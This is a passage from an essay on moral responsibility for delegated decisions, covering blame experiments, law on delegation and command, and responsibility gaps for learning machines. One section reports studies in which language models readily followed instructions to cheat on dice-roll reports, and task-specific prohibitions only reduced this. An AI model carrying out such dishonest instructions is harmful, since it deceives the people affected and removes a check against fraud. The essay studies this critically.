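This helps explain why it can be fair to make people pay for harm they aren't to blame for. After an accident, somebody has to bear the cost. If Mrs Weston doesn't pay for the broken kneecap, Mr Nettleship does, even though she was the one who drove into the lamp post. Blame doesn't have to fall on anyone, because harm can happen without anyone deserving resentment for it. Honoré adds that people take the credit when their choices turn out well by luck, so they can fairly bear the cost when their luck is bad, provided they are capable enough to come out ahead over time. That condition matters for Ana, who can't expect to come out ahead at correcting doses. Her liability would be easier to justify if the hospital or its insurer paid, as they usually would.

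None of this justifies a criminal conviction as easily, because a conviction expresses condemnation. Greenberg accepts that a civil defendant's negligence needn't reflect badly on them but thinks that a criminal defendant's must. Even so, criminal courts convict some people who aren't culpable. *Inferring Culpability from Negligence* (2025), which discusses Simester's work, suggests that writing every relevant moral vice into the law would make it too uncertain and give people too little warning of what it forbids. Judges have adopted the objective standard largely for reasons other than culpability, so it is poor evidence of who deserves blame.

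### Whom people blame

Ordinary people don't seem to make much allowance for inability either. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) recruited 250 people online and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories about Robyn, who supervises a car that has driven itself well for a long time. The car meets a situation it can't handle and asks Robyn to take over at once. Robyn fails, and the car crashes. In one story Robyn is paying full attention. In the others Robyn is looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

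Participants used 100-point scales to rate how aware Robyn, the driver, was and how able she was to take control, and then how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were. They understood that a distracted driver is less aware and less able to take over, but still held Robyn mainly responsible. In the researchers' statistical model, the baseline responsibility rating was about 78 points for Robyn, and was about 65 points lower for the car and 56 points lower for the manufacturer.

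Robyn's ability made almost no difference to how much responsibility participants assigned. Each extra point of ability went with only 0.07 points more responsibility, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If that estimate is right, a driver rated 40 points less able would get about three points less blame. Even at the top of the study's 99 per cent confidence interval, the reduction would be only about nine points.

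Many participants' comments suggest that they were thinking about derivative responsibility. They pointed out that Robyn had chosen to use the car and should have known from the manual what it required. This would explain why they blamed Robyn about as much for daydreaming as for looking at a screen, since Robyn had made the same choice to rely on the car in both cases. But Beckers and colleagues reply that it is unreasonable to expect anyone to watch a machine attentively for so long, and that even highly trained pilots struggle to do it. Drivers may not realise how much supervising the car dulls their reactions. If so, they are more like Ben than like the impostor, and choosing to use the car is a weak reason to blame them.

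The car itself tends to get less blame when a human shares control. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Either a human drove while a machine monitored, or a machine drove while a human monitored. When only one of them made a mistake, participants mostly blamed whichever it was. When both did, they blamed the human more in all five studies, though by very different amounts:

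| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories about shared control | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | The same kind of stories, in a study that also covered ordinary and fully automated cars | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Stories in which the car must hit either one person or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
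| 5 | 2,000 | Newspaper articles, with a representative US sample | 2.6 |

The direction is consistent, but the difference is small in the largest and most representative study, at 2.6 points. In the first study, the difference came from participants giving a machine 68 points of blame when another machine shared control, but only 57 when it was the main driver and a human was monitoring it, although it made the same mistake.

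Later experiments have found this pattern in some settings but not in others. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which about 1,800 people read about a bank's lending team that had caused some harm, such as discriminating against applicants, without learning which member was at fault. Participants held the human between 7 and 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined being that human. This seems to be because they saw the AI as less autonomous. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no such bias in three studies with 628 people. When the human and the machine acted independently, participants blamed whichever had broken a norm. The human may get extra blame mainly when people see the machine as the human's tool or subordinate.

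The study closest to Ana's situation is *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), in which 780 people read about a nurse whose hospital used an AI triage system. The system wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient then died. Participants blamed the nurse about equally whether she had to approve each decision or only step in when necessary, and much less when the system ran without her. The second of the study's two experiments also varied whether the system followed the reasons that mattered to the people involved, and whether anyone understood what it could and couldn't do. When these conditions weren't met, participants blamed the hospital's board and IT staff more, but blamed the nurse just as much.

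People assign less blame to someone who has less formal say. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study of legal decisions, average ratings of human responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale as the AI's role grew relative to the human's. People judge themselves similarly. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone and choose how to respond to ten emergencies, the last of which always ended in a crash. Those with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, but having six options rather than two made no significant difference.

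These studies suggest that people notice whether someone has a button and a choice, but pay much less attention to whether the person can use them well. If so, Ana's lack of skill may do little to protect her from blame. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments compared a trained overseer with an untrained one. Beckers and colleagues varied Robyn's attention, and people may be more forgiving of someone who was never trained than of someone who wasn't paying attention.

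### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, its human operators can take the blame for an accident over which they had little control. This protects the reputation of the system and the people behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve then jammed open and let water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core, so the operators relied on another gauge, which was misleading. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third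 of the core melted.

Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes that turned a small accident into a large one. But designers had built a control room that hid what was happening, and managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it. Unlike Ana, the operators were trained for their job, but they lacked accurate information.

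Elish's cases show how this kind of blame arises, but not how common it is, and an operator can be in a crumple zone and still deserve some blame. David Abbink, one of Beckers's co-authors, proposes a way to limit such blame in TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023). He thinks a person's responsibility should be proportional to their ability and authority to control the system, and that nobody should be responsible without a realistic chance to intervene. Ana had plenty of authority but almost no ability, so on this proposal she would bear little responsibility for missing the overdose. The hospital could still accurately report that its night manager had failed to override a dangerous dose, without mentioning that the director had given the job to someone who couldn't read the chart.

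## What does the person who delegated still answer for?

If Ana bears little responsibility for missing the overdose, people will look next at the director who gave her the button. Managers and military officers often say that you can delegate authority but not responsibility. This is true of only some kinds of responsibility. People can clearly hand over role responsibility, as the director did by giving Ana the duty of correcting wrong doses. Answerability is harder to get rid of. The patient's family can fairly ask the director why someone who couldn't read a dosing chart was in charge of the doses, and the director can't answer them just by saying that the job was delegated.

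Delegators don't always deserve *blame* when their delegates do something wrong, so the maxim is too harsh if it means that they do. A careful director can appoint an excellent pharmacist who then makes a careless mistake. The maxim is surely right if it means only that delegating a task doesn't erase the delegator's own faults, but we still have to work out what those faults might be.

### Four ways a delegator can be at fault

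A delegator can choose an unfit delegate, give bad instructions, fail to supervise, or keep a power to intervene and not use it when there is reason to.

Ana was a capable manager, but that didn't mean she could read a dosing chart. The director could have found out without knowing any pharmacology. Asking her might have been enough, since she knew she couldn't read one. If she had been too embarrassed to admit it, the chief pharmacist could have shown her ten old charts and asked which doses were wrong.

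The instructions made things worse by leaving Ana to make the one judgement she couldn't. With a rule to ring the pharmacist about any dose more than double the previous day's, she might have caught a dose that was several times too high.

Supervision would have given the director another chance to catch the problem. In the invented figures for her ward, 49 of every 50 doses that Ana cancelled were correct. A pharmacist reviewing a month of Ana's overrides would have noticed this, even if the director couldn't.

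The director also kept the power to take the button back. Having that power isn't a fault in itself, and the director couldn't use it while asleep. But suppose a nurse had rung at midnight to say that the dose in bed 4 looked far too high, and the director had told her to leave it to Ana. The director would then have to answer for not stepping in, having had both a reason and the time to do so.

Now suppose the director could not have known that Ana was unfit. She trained as a pharmacist and passed every test the hospital gave her. Then, a week before the overdose, a small stroke that nobody noticed left her unable to make sense of numbers. Most of the case against the director disappears:

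| Ground | Original case | Director could not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Gave the button to someone untrained without asking | No fault |
| Instructing | Left her a judgement she couldn't make | Fault only if the instructions would have failed a competent person too |
| Supervising | Had nobody check her overrides | Still a fault if nobody ever checked, but checks might not have caught the problem in time |
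| Not intervening | Left the arrangement in place | Fault only if something else gave a reason to act, such as the nurse's call |

The nurse's call matters in both cases because it is a warning about the dose rather than about Ana. A director who ignores it is at fault no matter how good the pharmacist on duty is supposed to be.

What a director could have known also changes over time. Perhaps nobody could have known on the day Ana was appointed that she was unfit, but after six months of bad overrides somebody should have. Delegators can learn things through supervision that they can't learn from interviews and certificates, so the ignorance that excuses a bad appointment may not excuse keeping that person in the job.

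If none of the four grounds applies, the director still owes the family an explanation and the ward a safer arrangement. But it would be unfair to resent the director for the overdose.

### Can two people be fully to blame?

All four grounds concern the director's own conduct. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, agrees with the philosopher Joel Feinberg that there is no "vicarious guilt", meaning that one person's bad attitudes can't directly make someone else blameworthy. But Blomberg argues that a person can be fully to blame for what another person freely does.

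In Blomberg's main case, Stringer wants a man called Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved and that Omar, who thinks the death was an accident, would probably take revenge if he learned the truth. Stringer tells him, expecting an 80 per cent chance that Mouzone will die. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does. Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer fires the gun himself, again with an 80 per cent chance of success. In both cases Stringer intends the death, foresees it and causes it in the way he planned, so Blomberg thinks Stringer is as much to blame for the killing in the first case as in the second. Omar is fully to blame as well.

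Anglo-American criminal law usually treats someone else's free and intentional act as breaking the link between the first person and the harm. Blomberg thinks this rule may have good policy reasons behind it but is wrong as a claim about morality.

If Blomberg is right, a delegator isn't less to blame just because the delegate is more to blame. Owens's officer can take on responsibility for confiscating the car without the soldier losing any, and anyone who thinks the soldier does lose some needs a further argument. The director's case is milder than Stringer's because nobody intended the overdose. Blomberg suggests that people who recklessly or negligently bring about someone else's wrongdoing can share responsibility for it but are less than fully to blame.

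### A logic of delegation

In *A Logic of Delegation*, Norman and Reed (2009) give a formal account in which delegators also keep responsibility for what they hand over. They developed it for software agents that pass tasks to one another, but most of their examples involve people.

Write T(x, a) for "x is responsible for action a being done", and S(x, P) for "x is responsible for bringing it about that P". One can be nested inside the other, so S(director, T(Ana, check)) means that the director is responsible for Ana's being responsible for the doses being checked. In slightly simplified form, a successful delegation then goes like this:

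1. The director tells Ana to make sure that the doses are checked. She now owes it to the director that T(Ana, check) becomes true.
2. Ana carries out the instruction wholeheartedly.
3. S(director, T(Ana, check)). This follows from line 2 by Norman and Reed's rule for satisfied instructions.
4. T(Ana, check). This follows from line 3, because people can be responsible for bringing something about only if it actually comes about.
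5. T(director, check). This also follows from line 3, by the old legal principle that whoever acts through another acts themselves.

Ana takes on a commitment in line 1 and discharges it in line 2. In lines 4 and 5, Ana gains responsibility and the director has it too, so "transfer" is a slightly misleading word here.

"Wholeheartedly" is a technical term from the philosopher Charles Hamblin. It means that from the moment of the instruction, Ana must have a strategy that would secure the result and act on it at every step. It doesn't count if the result comes about by accident or would have come about anyway. Ana has no such strategy for catching wrong doses by reading charts, because she lacks the skill. She could have one if she rang the pharmacist about every dose. That would be a second delegation, and the same five lines would apply with Ana in the director's place.

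Norman and Reed also show how to write an instruction that forbids the delegate from passing the task on. This makes sense when the delegate is the best person for the job, but it is a terrible instruction for an unskilled delegate, because passing the task on is the only way she could succeed.

When applied to the night of the overdose, the derivation stops at line 2 because nobody competent checked the dose. The five lines explain why the director can take credit when delegation works, but they don't establish who answers for a failure.

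Norman and Reed use another example for disasters, in which a mental health consultant releases a patient from a closed ward and the patient goes home and murders his family. They accept a principle that makes the consultant responsible for the fact that the murders became possible. They reject a stronger one, under which the consultant could be directly responsible for the murders. The weaker principle fits a charge of professional negligence, while the stronger one might support a charge of manslaughter or murder. Even under the weaker principle, culpability depends on factors such as what the consultant could foresee.

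The director similarly made it possible for a bad dose to get past an overseer who couldn't recognise it. But making a harm possible is a very weak connection to it, since the electrician who wired Ana's terminal did that too.

### Responsibility up and down a hierarchy

Himmelreich (2023) proposes a stricter connection in *Difference-making and the control relation that grounds responsibility in hierarchical groups*. In one example, a commander orders her soldiers to shoot an innocent man. Each soldier goes to a different post, and the man passes Bert's first, so Bert shoots him. Bert can point out that if he had refused, another soldier would have shot the man, and the commander can point out that she never fired a shot.

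On Himmelreich's account, a person makes a difference to an outcome if it would not have happened without their intention, and if that intention would have led to it reliably, even in slightly different circumstances. The second condition keeps responsibility from spreading too far. Suppose the only knife sharpener in town sharpens a customer's kitchen knives and she cuts herself. She wouldn't have been cut without him, and he may have foreseen that she could be. But sharp knives don't reliably lead to cuts, so he didn't control her injury.

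The commander meets both conditions for the outcome that the man is shot. Bert doesn't, because he couldn't have prevented it, but he does meet them for the narrower outcome that the man is shot *by Bert*. The commander controls whether the man is shot, while Bert controls only whether he is the one who shoots. Himmelreich uses this to explain why people often hold superiors more responsible than subordinates. After German reunification, for example, courts gave commanders longer sentences than soldiers for shootings at the Berlin Wall.

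Bert's half of the account seems a little too easy. Anyone who does something makes a difference to whether *they* did it, so we learn only that Bert shot the man, not how much that matters when someone else was ready to. Himmelreich can reply that responsibility depends on what people know and intend as well as on what they control. In some groups, responsibility may even decrease towards the top, because soldiers in the field know what is happening and their commanders don't.

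The hospital director fails both conditions for the overdose in bed 4. Without Ana the same dose might well have gone ahead, and appointing her didn't reliably lead to an overdose that night. The director may have made a difference to something broader, which is whether anyone on the ward could recognise a bad dose. But if the director would otherwise have appointed nobody, appointing Ana made almost no difference to that, whereas it made a big difference if the alternative was a pharmacist. That seems wrong, because a director who was prepared to do something even more careless would look better.

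Himmelreich says the account covers control *within* a hierarchy, not control over how someone sets it up. The director's worst mistakes were in setting up the arrangement, so the four grounds are a better guide to them.

### How much control do courts require?

Courts also hold people liable for what others do, and different legal tests require different kinds of control.

Vicarious liability makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. English judges once justified this by saying that a master could tell a servant how to do the job. That reasoning was hard to apply to hospitals, whose governors couldn't tell a surgeon how to operate. In *Hillyer v St Bartholomew's Hospital* (1909), the Court of Appeal held that a hospital had to take care in choosing competent staff but wasn't liable for their professional mistakes. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), the same court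 held a hospital liable after treatment left a patient with a useless hand. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court explained that the relevant control is the employer's ability to direct what employees do, not how they do it.

English courts therefore no longer apply anything like the competence condition to employers. A hospital can be liable for a surgeon's mistake even if nobody in its management could have recognised or prevented it. If a court found Ana negligent, the director wouldn't be vicariously liable, because the hospital, not the director, employs her.

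Employers usually aren't vicariously liable for independent contractors, but they remain responsible for some duties even when a contractor performs them. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl had suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable if the people running the lesson had been careless. The girl was in the school's care, she had no say in how it arranged her lessons, and the school had handed over part of its job of looking after her. Lawyers call this a "non-delegable duty", a confusing name because the school could delegate the teaching but not the liability. This is the legal rule closest to the maxim, and it rests on how much the child depended on the school rather than on how closely the school controlled the swimming teacher.

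The criminal responsibility of commanders requires much more. Himmelreich traces the modern doctrine to the conviction of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for the massacre in Manila in 1945. International courts now require the commander to have had "effective control" over the people who committed the crimes, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish what they did. Neither rank nor influence is enough. The commander must also have known about the crimes, or had reason to know, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, it is enough that a military commander *should* have known.

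These requirements are close to the grounds of failing to supervise and failing to intervene. They also allow for practical limits on what a commander can do. In 2018 the court's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges hadn't taken enough account of how hard it was for him to investigate and punish troops in another country.

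### When is an armed group's conduct a state's?

Governments sometimes delegate fighting to groups outside their own armed forces, and international courts have disagreed about when those groups' crimes count as the state's.

The United States funded, trained, armed and helped to organise the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. In *Nicaragua v United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that this support, even together with a part in choosing targets and planning, wasn't enough to make the contras' violations of the laws of war American acts. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, which included laying mines in Nicaraguan harbours and giving the contras a manual that encouraged unlawful acts.

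The appeals judges of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal rejected that test in *Prosecutor v Tadić* (1999). Duško Tadić was a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against prisoners and civilians. Some of the charges applied only if the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting for the government in Belgrade. The judges held that a state needs only "overall control" of an organised military group for the group to count as acting on its behalf. Beyond providing money and equipment, the state must help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity, but it needn't direct each operation. For individuals and unorganised groups, the judges still required specific instructions or later approval.

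The International Court of Justice returned to the question in 2007, in its judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. At Srebrenica in July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 men and boys. The court said that overall control might be a suitable test of whether a war is international, but that using it to decide what a state is responsible for would stretch the connection between a state's conduct and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". It applied the stricter test and found that the killings weren't Serbia's acts, but that Serbia had broken its duty to *prevent* genocide, because it had influence over the Bosnian Serbs, knew of the serious risk and did nothing.

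Antonio Cassese, one of the judges in *Tadić*, criticised the 2007 judgment. The concern is that a government could escape responsibility by funding and organising a militia while taking care never to order a particular crime. But a broad test could hold a state responsible for massacres it didn't want and couldn't have stopped. The duty to prevent partly addresses both concerns, because a court can condemn a government for what it failed to do without treating the militia's crimes as the government's own. However, this is a lesser finding than genocide, and in 2007 the court didn't order Serbia to pay compensation for it.

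When courts judge a commander, "effective control" means an ability to prevent or punish crimes, but when they judge a state, it means control of particular operations. "Overall control" in *Tadić* is a legal test of how deeply a state is involved in a group's military activity. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio mean something different by the overall control they think the office staff have over their lights. A government might have one kind of overall control without the other. It might help to plan a militia's campaigns but be unable to make it stop fighting, or it might be able to shut down a militia whose campaigns it has never helped to plan.

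### Whom do people punish?

Courts have to give reasons for holding a delegator liable. Several experiments have looked at what people do when they can punish whomever they like.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) ran games with 920 students in Zurich. In the main version, four players share 20 points. The first player can choose a fair split, in which everyone gets 5, or an unfair one, in which the first two players get 9 each and the last two get 1 each. The first player can also delegate the choice to the second. One of the last two players can then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the other players, divided however they like.

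When the first player chose the unfair split, the others took away 4.27 points on average. When the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair split, the first player lost only 1.31 points and the second lost 3.96. Delegating was therefore the most profitable choice, leaving the first player with an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. People seemed to realise this. When nobody could punish, 17 per cent of first players delegated, but when punishment was possible, 56 per cent did. In a version with ten rounds, the share rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five, and the punishers never came to recognise the tactic.

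Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people hold each player responsible according to how much that player raised the chance of an unfair split. Given the choices people actually made, that chance was about 39 per cent at the start of the game. The first player raised it to 40 per cent by delegating, and the second player raised it to 100 per cent by choosing the unfair split. By this measure, the first player would bear only about 2 per cent of the responsibility. But the first player received about a quarter of the punishment, perhaps because people noticed that the first player could have guaranteed a fair split and didn't.

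In 2013, Oexl and Zachary Grossman published a test of what happens when the delegate has no power to be fair. In their experiment, 236 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played for $20 in groups of four. The first player could again choose a fair split, choose an unfair one or delegate. But the second player could only choose which of the other two players got $2 and which got nothing. In another version, the second player clicked a button and a computer picked one of these unfair splits at random.

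| Experiment | Who chose the unfair split | Taken from first player | Taken from second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher (points) | First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| | Second player | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| | A die, after the first player delegated to it | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| Oexl (dollars) | First player | 2.58 | 0.95 |
| | Second player, with no fair option | 1.92 | 1.72 |

The second player lost an extra 77 cents for making a choice, even though none of the options was fair. The first player was punished less, although delegating had made an unfair split certain. When the second player only clicked a button, the punishment didn't shift significantly to them. People seem to blame whoever appears to make the decision, even if the decision doesn't matter.

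Delegating doesn't always shift blame, though. Garofalo and Rott (2018), in *Shifting blame*, studied decision-makers who used a spokesperson to announce an unfair decision. Recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more than when the decision-maker announced it. The difference came from the style of delivery. Spokespersons were more likely than decision-makers to express regret instead of arguing that the decision was necessary, and recipients seem to have seen this as an attempt to shift blame.

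These are good experiments on how people punish, but they don't show who deserves punishment. If blameworthiness depended on how people punish, anyone planning to treat others unfairly could become less blameworthy by hiring a powerless assistant to make the announcement or click the button. Most people would say instead that the punishers had made a mistake, but punishers can be mistaken only if desert depends on something other than what they do.

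The points also may not measure blame alone. Punishers took a little from second players who had done nothing, perhaps because those players had ended up with more money. Punishers also had only seven points to take, which forced some of them to divide up their punishment. In Bartling and Fischbacher's main version, 29 of 71 punishers took all seven points from a first player who chose the unfair split, leaving none for anyone else. An experiment like this can't easily detect someone who thinks, as Blomberg does, that two people can both be fully to blame.

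None of these delegates lacked skill either, since anyone can pick a split. The results therefore concern delegates who are unwilling to be fair or forbidden to be. People might judge a delegator more harshly for appointing someone like Ana, or they might not notice the difference.

### Delegating dishonesty to AI

Delegating can also change what the delegator is willing to ask for. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 studies with more than 8,000 people. In many of the studies, participants saw the result of a die roll, and higher reported numbers earned more money. Some participants reported the numbers themselves, and others had a machine report them.

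The preprint *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that people requested cheating more often when they could get a machine to cheat without telling it what to do. About 95 per cent of people were honest when they did the reporting themselves. About 75 per cent were honest when they gave the machine explicit rules about what to report, and 12 to 16 per cent chose full honesty when they only set a general goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. Requests for cheating rose whether or not people had a choice about delegating.

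These studies measured what delegators did, not whom others blamed, but they are relevant to bad instruction as a ground for holding the delegator responsible. Ana's director gave a vague instruction out of carelessness, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit, knowing that the machine will probably lie, is vague on purpose. They may feel less responsible because they never asked for a lie, but they intended the extra money and could foresee how the machine would get it. By Blomberg's reasoning about Stringer, that is enough for them to be fully to blame.

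Köbis and colleagues also found that language models available at the time were far more likely than human delegates to carry out instructions to cheat outright. Explicit prohibitions written for the particular task reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. An employee who is given a dishonest order may refuse, and that possibility protects other people. Delegators who replace the employee with a machine that rarely refuses remove this check on their instructions, so they have more reason to be careful about what they ask for.

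## Who is responsible when the delegate is a machine?

A machine that rarely refuses an order also can't be blamed for carrying it out. The hospital's dosing system gets 98 of every 100 doses right, which makes it far better at the task than Ana, but resenting it for the other two would be pointless. Ana could owe a patient's family an apology, but she can't tell a good dose from a bad one. If the competent party can't be blamed, the blame has to fall on people who did none of the work, or on nobody. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it.

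### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. A manufacturer writes an operating manual that specifies what the machine will do, and anyone who uses the machine as the manual describes accepts responsibility for the results. Matthias thinks the manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

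Learning machines don't fit this pattern because they change their own rules while they work. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from the building's traffic. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, since the lifts had been adjusting their own settings. In another, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so Matthias doesn't regard these as defects that a better manufacturer would have removed.

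*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) asks whether the programmer, the commander or the weapon itself would be responsible if an autonomous weapon took part in an atrocity. Neither the program nor the commander's order determines what such a weapon will do, so Sparrow excuses both people if they weren't negligent. He compares blaming the programmer to blaming parents for what their adult children do. Punishing the weapon would be senseless because it can't suffer. Sparrow also objects to an army holding the commander responsible anyway, because officers would then sometimes answer for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

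Together, Matthias and Sparrow offer something like this argument:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it.
2. When a learning machine causes a harm, nobody who built, deployed or used it had enough control over what it did. (This is the premise about control.)
3. So no human is to blame.
4. The machine can't bear blame either.
5. Some of these harms call for blame.
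6. So some harms call for blame that nobody can bear.

Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use these weapons, because he thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Matthias thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic, and concludes that society has to face the gap.

The premise about control is easiest to accept for particular events. Nobody could have controlled the lifts on the day the executive got stuck, but the manufacturer could have made them answer every call within five minutes, whatever they learned about the traffic. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without warning buyers, but treats this as a separate matter.

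A lack of control also doesn't create a responsibility gap by itself. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. A gap exists only if somebody *ought* to be to blame, and the argument needs a separate reason to think so.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, doubts Sparrow's reason for excusing the machine. A weapon with a mental life as rich as the one Sparrow imagines might be able to suffer, and it isn't obvious that responsibility requires the ability to suffer. Porter agrees that the systems of the time weren't moral agents, but thinks future ones might bear a little responsibility if they acted out of real regard for others. Miller (2025) argues more directly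 that machines aren't responsible because they can't recognise moral reasons *as* moral reasons. They can only follow stand-ins that people have chosen, such as a rule to shoot only at armed figures in a certain uniform with nobody near them.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have demanded "meaningful human control", the kind of human control that keeps people responsible for what a system does. For several years hardly anyone explained what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They don't think a person's presence is enough, since that person might only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They start from Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control, in which a person acts from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. They then treat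 the machine as part of that mechanism, which gives them two conditions they call tracking and tracing.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on, so that its behaviour would change to match if either were different. A system can get the right results without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to have learned to sort photos of wolves from photos of huskies perfectly. It had actually learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photos, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a dosing system might do well only because most patients on the ward weigh about the same, and then badly overdose a very light patient.

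A system can meet this condition and still do something terrible. Suppose a commander knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. The weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she is plainly to blame. Engineers can also meet the condition by simplifying the machine's environment instead of improving the machine. A self-driving car that can't handle cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself.

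The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects.

This is a competence condition, because having a job title or a button to press isn't enough to meet it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing should ensure that some people are able and motivated to prevent accidents, as well as help find someone to blame afterwards. But they allow the competent person to be anywhere in the chain, which makes the condition weaker than it first appears.

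Suppose an engineer called Ines designed the dosing system and knows that it makes mistakes with patients whose kidneys are failing. Ana can override the system.

| Ines, who knows the system's limits | Ana | Who meets the tracing condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts that she may have to answer for wrong doses | Has no training | Ines |
| Assumes that the hospital's staff will answer for them | Knows she will have to answer, but thinks the system is nearly perfect | Nobody |
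| Assumes that the hospital's staff will answer for them | Has learned the system's limits and knows she will have to answer | Ana |

The middle row is adapted from a case in the paper. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will deal with the consequences. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Together they have all the understanding the condition requires, but no single person has both parts of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say there is arguably a responsibility gap here.

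The top row is more troubling because the arrangement passes the tracing test even though Ines is asleep in another city and the only person on the ward who can stop a dose can't read the chart. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that Ines knows the software but doesn't really understand its effects on the ward if she thinks a pharmacist will be checking the doses. That is a good reply, but it makes the condition very demanding for a designer who sells to 300 hospitals and can't know who works nights at each one. Someone else, probably the hospital director, would have to find out what Ines knows about the machine and combine it with what the hospital knows about Ana.

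Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give users a related duty. Before a flight, a pilot should check, or have someone else check, that the cockpit will allow them to do what they ought to do in an emergency. Designers have a duty not to make such checks too difficult. Ana couldn't have tested the dosing system herself, but she could have asked which patients it gets wrong, and Ines should have made that easy to find out.

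### Which reasons should a machine track?

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet, so she has a motivating reason. If the day will be dry, she has no normative reason to take it.

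Suppose a doctor on Ana's ward types in a weight of 80 kilograms for a patient who weighs 50. A system that tracked the doctor's motivating reasons would give a dose for an 80-kilogram person, as she intended. To track her normative reasons, it would have to respond to the patient's real weight.

Earlier writers on meaningful human control often described it as a system tracking people's intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp argues that the system must track normative reasons, because the theory's appeal comes from accounts of individual responsibility. On those accounts, addicts have very strong motivating reasons to continue, but they lack control because they can't respond to the good reasons they have to stop.

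If Veluwenkamp is right, the tracking condition mainly tests the *machine's* competence. A system with accurate scales and good pharmacology might respond to the facts about a patient better than anyone on the ward, even if no one there understood how it worked. The tracing condition then has to connect the machine to people.

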